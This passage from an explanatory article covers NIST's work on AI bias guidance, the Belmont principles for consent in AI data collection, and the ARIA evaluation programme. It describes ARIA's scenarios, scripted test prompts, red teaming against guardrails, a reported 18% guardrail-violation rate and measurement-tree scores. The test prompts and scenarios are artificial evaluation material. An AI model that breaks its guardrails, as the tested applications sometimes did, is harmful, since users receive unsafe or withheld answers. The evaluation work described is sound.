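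Schwartz and colleagues want organizations to give reviewers clear authority and support, and to work out which tasks people and software do well together. They also recommend human-centred design, in which developers first study the users, their tasks and their surroundings, then test prototypes and revise them. This was already standard practice in Greene's field. They cite, among other examples, a 2017 NIST usability handbook for public safety technology, led by Greene's frequent co-author Mary Theofanos. For AI, they extend the method to people who never use the system but are affected by its decisions, and advise consulting them before deciding to build it.

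### From the 2021 draft to the 2022 version

Only Schwartz is a named author of both versions of the bias document. She wrote the earlier version, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), with Elham Tabassi of NIST and Leann Down and Adam Jonas of the company Parenthetic. She wrote the final version with Greene, Apostol Vassilev of NIST's computer security division, Lori Perine of NIST and the University of Maryland, and Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall of BNH.AI, a law firm specialising in AI.

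The document grew from 30 pages to 86. The draft covered a system's three stages, from planning to deployment, and had a glossary of biases. The final version added the three categories, a chapter on human factors, and a section on discrimination law that the team wrote in response to public comments.

Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, objected in a comment published by NIST that the draft defined societal bias as "an adaptable byproduct of human cognition", which he said is not how sociologists understand it. The final version drops that wording from its glossary and treats the bias of institutions separately from that of individuals. As with the explainability report, the new material on human factors coincides with Greene's arrival, but the document does not credit it to anyone in particular.

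### Where the documents stand in 2026

NIST drew on both documents for its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, which gives organizations voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of their AI systems. The framework uses the same three categories of bias and a version of Broniatowski's distinction between explaining and interpreting. Neither document is legally binding, so lenders and employers must still look to credit and discrimination law for their obligations.

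In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from the framework. The recommendation does not mention the 2022 bias guidance, which also discusses diversity, equity and inclusion. In that guidance, Schwartz and colleagues argue that developers from similar backgrounds tend to make similar misjudgements, so organizations should include people with varied experience and expertise. They also write that relying on employees' demographic traits to find problems is insufficient and may be unfair to those employees.

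Much of the guidance does not depend on that passage. To find the faults in the hiring example, a firm would still have to compare its program's results across groups, whatever the framework calls that comparison. In May 2026 NIST still listed the guidance by Schwartz and colleagues among its publications and advised readers to use it with the rest of NIST's AI series.

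## How has Greene applied research on people to AI since 2024?

Greene's clearest public position on AI concerns the people whose data train it. *Avoiding Past Mistakes in Unethical Human Subjects Research*, published in the magazine *Computer* in February 2024, argued that AI researchers should adopt the principles that already protect volunteers in medical and psychological studies. Greene was first author, and her co-authors were her NIST colleagues Mary Theofanos, Craig Watson, Anne Andrews and Eyeisha Barron. She has also worked on an interview study of attitudes to AI and on ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme that tests AI applications partly by observing people using them.

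### Applying the Belmont Report to AI

The principles come from the Belmont Report, which set out three for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A US national commission published the report in 1979 after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left Black men untreated for decades to observe the disease. In 1991 federal agencies turned the principles into a regulation, the Common Rule, which requires researchers to get informed consent. It covers research that the government carries out or funds, so companies training AI with their own money don't have to follow it.

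Greene and her co-authors want all research involving people, including in industry, to follow the principles. As NIST summarised the argument when the paper came out, respect for persons would mean asking people before using their data, which developers often fail to do when they copy text and pictures from the web. Beneficence would mean designing studies to keep the risk to participants low.

Justice would mean choosing participants fairly. The Belmont commission worried mainly about researchers who used people they should have left alone, but AI researchers more often leave out people they should include. For example, a face recognition program trained mostly on one demographic group is worse at telling people in other groups apart.

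The paper is the authors' own work and not official NIST guidance. "We're not advocating more government regulation," Greene said. "We're advocating thoughtfulness." She described it as a starting point for discussion and acknowledged that private companies can choose whether to adopt ethical review. That choice is also the proposal's main weakness, because a company that asks for consent does more work and gets less data than a competitor that doesn't ask.

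### Why consent is difficult for scraped data

AI researchers often fail to mention consent even when they recruit people directly. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023), a researcher at Google DeepMind, examined papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS. About 9% involved collecting new data from people. Of those, only 26% mentioned independent ethical review and 18% mentioned consent (44% at NeurIPS but under 3% at AAAI). McKee used a language model to read the papers, and some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it. Still, the results support Greene's view that AI researchers could borrow good habits from older fields.

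Consent is harder to get for scraped data than from a volunteer in a psychology study, because a developer who copies billions of web pages often can't tell who wrote them, let alone contact everyone they mention. People who later change their minds can't easily remove their data's influence from a trained model. Extending the Common Rule to companies wouldn't solve these problems, because the rule exempts much research on publicly available information. Companies would have to apply the principle of respect for persons more strictly than the rule requires.

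Consent can also conflict with justice. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people in each of two groups for permission to use their photographs, and 800 people in the first group but only 200 in the second agree. A dataset of those photographs would have the kind of exclusion Greene and her co-authors warn about. The developer could recruit more people from the second group, but McKee points out that collecting data from vulnerable people puts their privacy at risk, and that minority communities may suffer if police use the improved system.

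Mary L. Gray, who works in academia and at an industry research centre, raised a different objection in *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (2024), an article for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Gray considers the Belmont principles a good start but too individualistic, since the commission wrote them for a researcher dealing with separate participants. An AI model makes predictions about whole groups, so even if everyone in the training data agreed to take part, a company could use the model on others like them who never did. Gray therefore also wants the affected communities to help decide which risks and rewards are acceptable.

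Gray's example of good practice is ASL Citizen, a collection of about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language. The signers gave informed consent and could withdraw their data at any time. Consent is therefore workable when researchers build a dataset for a known purpose, but nobody has shown that it can work for text scraped from the whole web. For this reason, the Belmont principles fit purpose-built datasets and tests with users much better than the training of large language models.

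### What the public and experts think of AI

Greene has also argued more generally for designing AI around people. In the abstract of her talk *From Brain to Bytes*, she wrote that old design rules such as "know thy user" still apply to AI, but that AI is harder to measure and evaluate than earlier technology. She also asked what the risks are if AI is not human-centred, but did not name particular dangers.

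To learn what people think AI is, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts for *Reflection of Its Creators*. Greene was third of the six authors. Ideas about humanness and ethics were central in both groups. Participants explained what AI is like in terms of humanness, the traits that people think set humans apart from other intelligent actors. When they talked about ethics, they tended to stress that people make AI and decide how to use it. The two groups held similar views but expressed them slightly differently.

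Ethics may have been prominent partly because the interviewers brought it up. The list of questions published by Jensen and colleagues shows that interviewers could ask participants what "ethical AI" meant to them, and could also ask about trust and privacy. None of the questions was directly about how AI compares with people, so the interview is less likely to have prompted the finding about humanness. The public sample was also unusually well educated, with 20 of the 25 holding at least a bachelor's degree, and nobody was 60 or older, so the study is better evidence of how people reason about AI than of how common each view is.

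### How ARIA tests an application

Developers usually evaluate an AI model by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that these scores are a poor measure of risk. A false answer does harm only if someone sees it, believes it and acts on it, and a system that performs well can still have bad effects. ARIA therefore has people use AI applications in set situations and records what happens.

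Reva Schwartz, who had led the 2022 bias guidance, led ARIA when it began in 2024. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, Theodore Jensen led the tests with ordinary users and Razvan Amironesei led the annotation of conversations. Craig Greenberg worked on the scoring method, and Patrick Hall, an outside associate, worked on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The overview lists Greene as a contributor, apparently to the tests with ordinary users. She is also listed fourth among the pilot report's eight authors.

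In that report, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, described a trial with seven applications from five organizations. Schlenoff (2025), in *Overview of AI and Forensic Science at NIST*, named the five as OpenAI, Cohere, RAND, Krish and CSA. The team wrote three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk:

| Scenario | What the user wants | Risk it stands in for |
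|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without its plot twists | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | A meal that fits their diet and preferences | Harmful bias in personalised answers |
| Pathfinder | Accurate help with planning a trip | False information stated confidently |

The substitutes let volunteers attack a system without handling anything dangerous. But an application that protects plot twists may not protect medical records as well, since developers may train it to treat the two differently. The pilot also tested only chatbots, so it gives little evidence about AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

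Each scenario has three levels of testing. At the first, model testing, staff run a fixed script to check that the application can do its job. The script for the Meal Planner is in the instructions and questionnaires that NIST (2025) published with the pilot report. It begins with a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then asks for versions that suit a vegetarian, a $50 budget, a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease. One prompt adds "the more raw, the better", which a safe application should not simply accept.

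In red teaming, people try to break the application's guardrails, the rules about what it may tell a user. For the Meal Planner, they might try to get a recipe containing an ingredient the user cannot eat. They can also succeed by making the application withhold food information it should provide, so an application cannot pass by refusing everything.

Field testing is closest to Greene's earlier research. Ordinary users plan a meal of their own and chat with the application until they feel they have what they need. They rate its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and say whether the meal broke their dietary restrictions and how likely they are to cook it. The last answer gives the researchers some indication of whether a bad recipe would have led to a bad meal, although nobody watches the users cook.

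These testers are research participants, so the Belmont principles apply directly to ARIA. Schwartz and colleagues required NIST's Research Protections Office to approve every test with users. Anne Andrews, who directs that office, co-wrote the Belmont paper. In *NIST Human Research Protections Program*, Andrews (2024) traced the Belmont paper to discussions in 2022 between the office and staff of Greene's laboratory. She also listed a planned study of whether people understood the information sheet for ARIA's field tests, which would help NIST write better consent materials.

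NIST planned to publish the conversations after removing identifying details, which creates a privacy risk that the sheet has to explain. Gray recalls that AOL released 20 million search queries without names in 2006, and reporters identified one user within days from her searches. A field tester who types in their allergies and travel plans could be identified in a similar way.

### What the annotators found

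The team annotated 508 conversations, recording, among other things, whether the answers were out of date, whether the dialogue felt unnatural and whether the application had violated a guardrail. NIST initially counted 185 "yes" and 445 "no" judgements on guardrail violations. In another 334 cases, the annotators could not tell or had not reached the question.

The team then calibrated the judgements to help annotators apply the labels consistently. The calibrated set contained 49 violations (18%) and 218 non-violations. Before calibration, violations made up 29% of the definite judgements. The calibrated set is less than half as large, so the drop may partly reflect which judgements it contains.

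The 18% violation rate combines results from different applications, scenarios and all three levels of testing, including red teaming, in which people tried to cause violations. It therefore doesn't measure the chance that a user planning dinner would encounter one.

### A measurement tree for the Meal Planner

Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief who also co-wrote the explainable AI report, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system's performance. ARIA addresses this with the measurement tree, a metric in which each node summarises the results below it, so a reader can trace the overall score back to individual answers. *Branching Out* (2025), by Greenberg, Hall, Jensen, Greene and Amironesei, sets out the mathematics and applies it to the pilot.

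The trees in the pilot measure "validity and reliability" risk, roughly the risk that an application does not do its job properly. The researchers converted every annotation and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. With a linear conversion, a user's helpfulness rating of six out of seven becomes 1.67, which is the Meal Planner's score on that question.

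One application's tree for the Meal Planner looks like this above the level of individual questions:

| Testing level | Annotators | Testers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | none | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

The 6.30 for model testing is the average of the annotators' scores on five questions: 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95. Model testing has no score from testers because the prompts came from a script. At the other two levels, the combined score is the average of the annotators' and testers' scores, apart from small rounding differences.

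For the overall score, Greenberg and colleagues specify the maximum instead of the average:

$$\max(6.30,\;3.39,\;2.80)=6.30$$

An average would have given

$$\frac{6.30+3.39+2.80}{3}\approx 4.16.$$

Using the maximum is more cautious because good results at two levels cannot offset a bad result at the third, but it also means one unreliable result can determine the whole score. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores in this application's model testing came from small samples. Even with a perfect field testing score of zero, the overall score would still have been 6.30.

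The tree also shows a disagreement that the overall score doesn't show. Annotators judged the scripted conversations harshly, but ordinary users were fairly content. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, much as voters in Greene's early studies could like a machine without voting more accurately on it. Alternatively, the application may handle scripted prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. Within field testing, users also reported less risk than annotators did, which fits the first explanation. But this evidence is weak, because the two groups answered different questions and the pilot had only 19 field testers.

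The other two published examples, TV Spoilers and Pathfinder, had overall scores of 4.29 and 2.88. NIST warns that the scores cannot be compared because each application did a different task, so Meal Planner is not necessarily riskier than Pathfinder. Greenberg and colleagues also had no measure of uncertainty, so they could not tell whether a difference between two scores was larger than chance would produce.

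Even two applications tested on the same task may have no clear order. Under the mathematical definition, one tree ranks below another only if it scores no higher at any node. Suppose one application scores 2 in red teaming and 5 in field testing, and another scores 3 and 4, where lower is better. The first resists attacks better and the second serves ordinary users better, so a buyer has to decide which matters more. A ranking by maximum score would put the second application ahead, because its maximum is 4 and the first's is 5.

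### The 2026 planning manual

On 18 September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Jensen, Przybocki, Monica Kodwani, Greene, Hall, Amironesei and Greenberg. NIST says the manual outlines the components needed to evaluate an AI application in the ARIA style. The pilot report explained what one team did with seven applications, whereas the manual is meant to help plan new evaluations. ARIA is not a certification scheme, and Schwartz and colleagues had written that NIST does not set pass marks in its evaluations. An organization that follows the approach must therefore still decide how much risk to accept.

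Eleven days after the manual appeared, the White House issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. NIST has since added a notice to its description of ARIA, stating that it completed the work before the order was issued and that the order does not require changes to historical documents.
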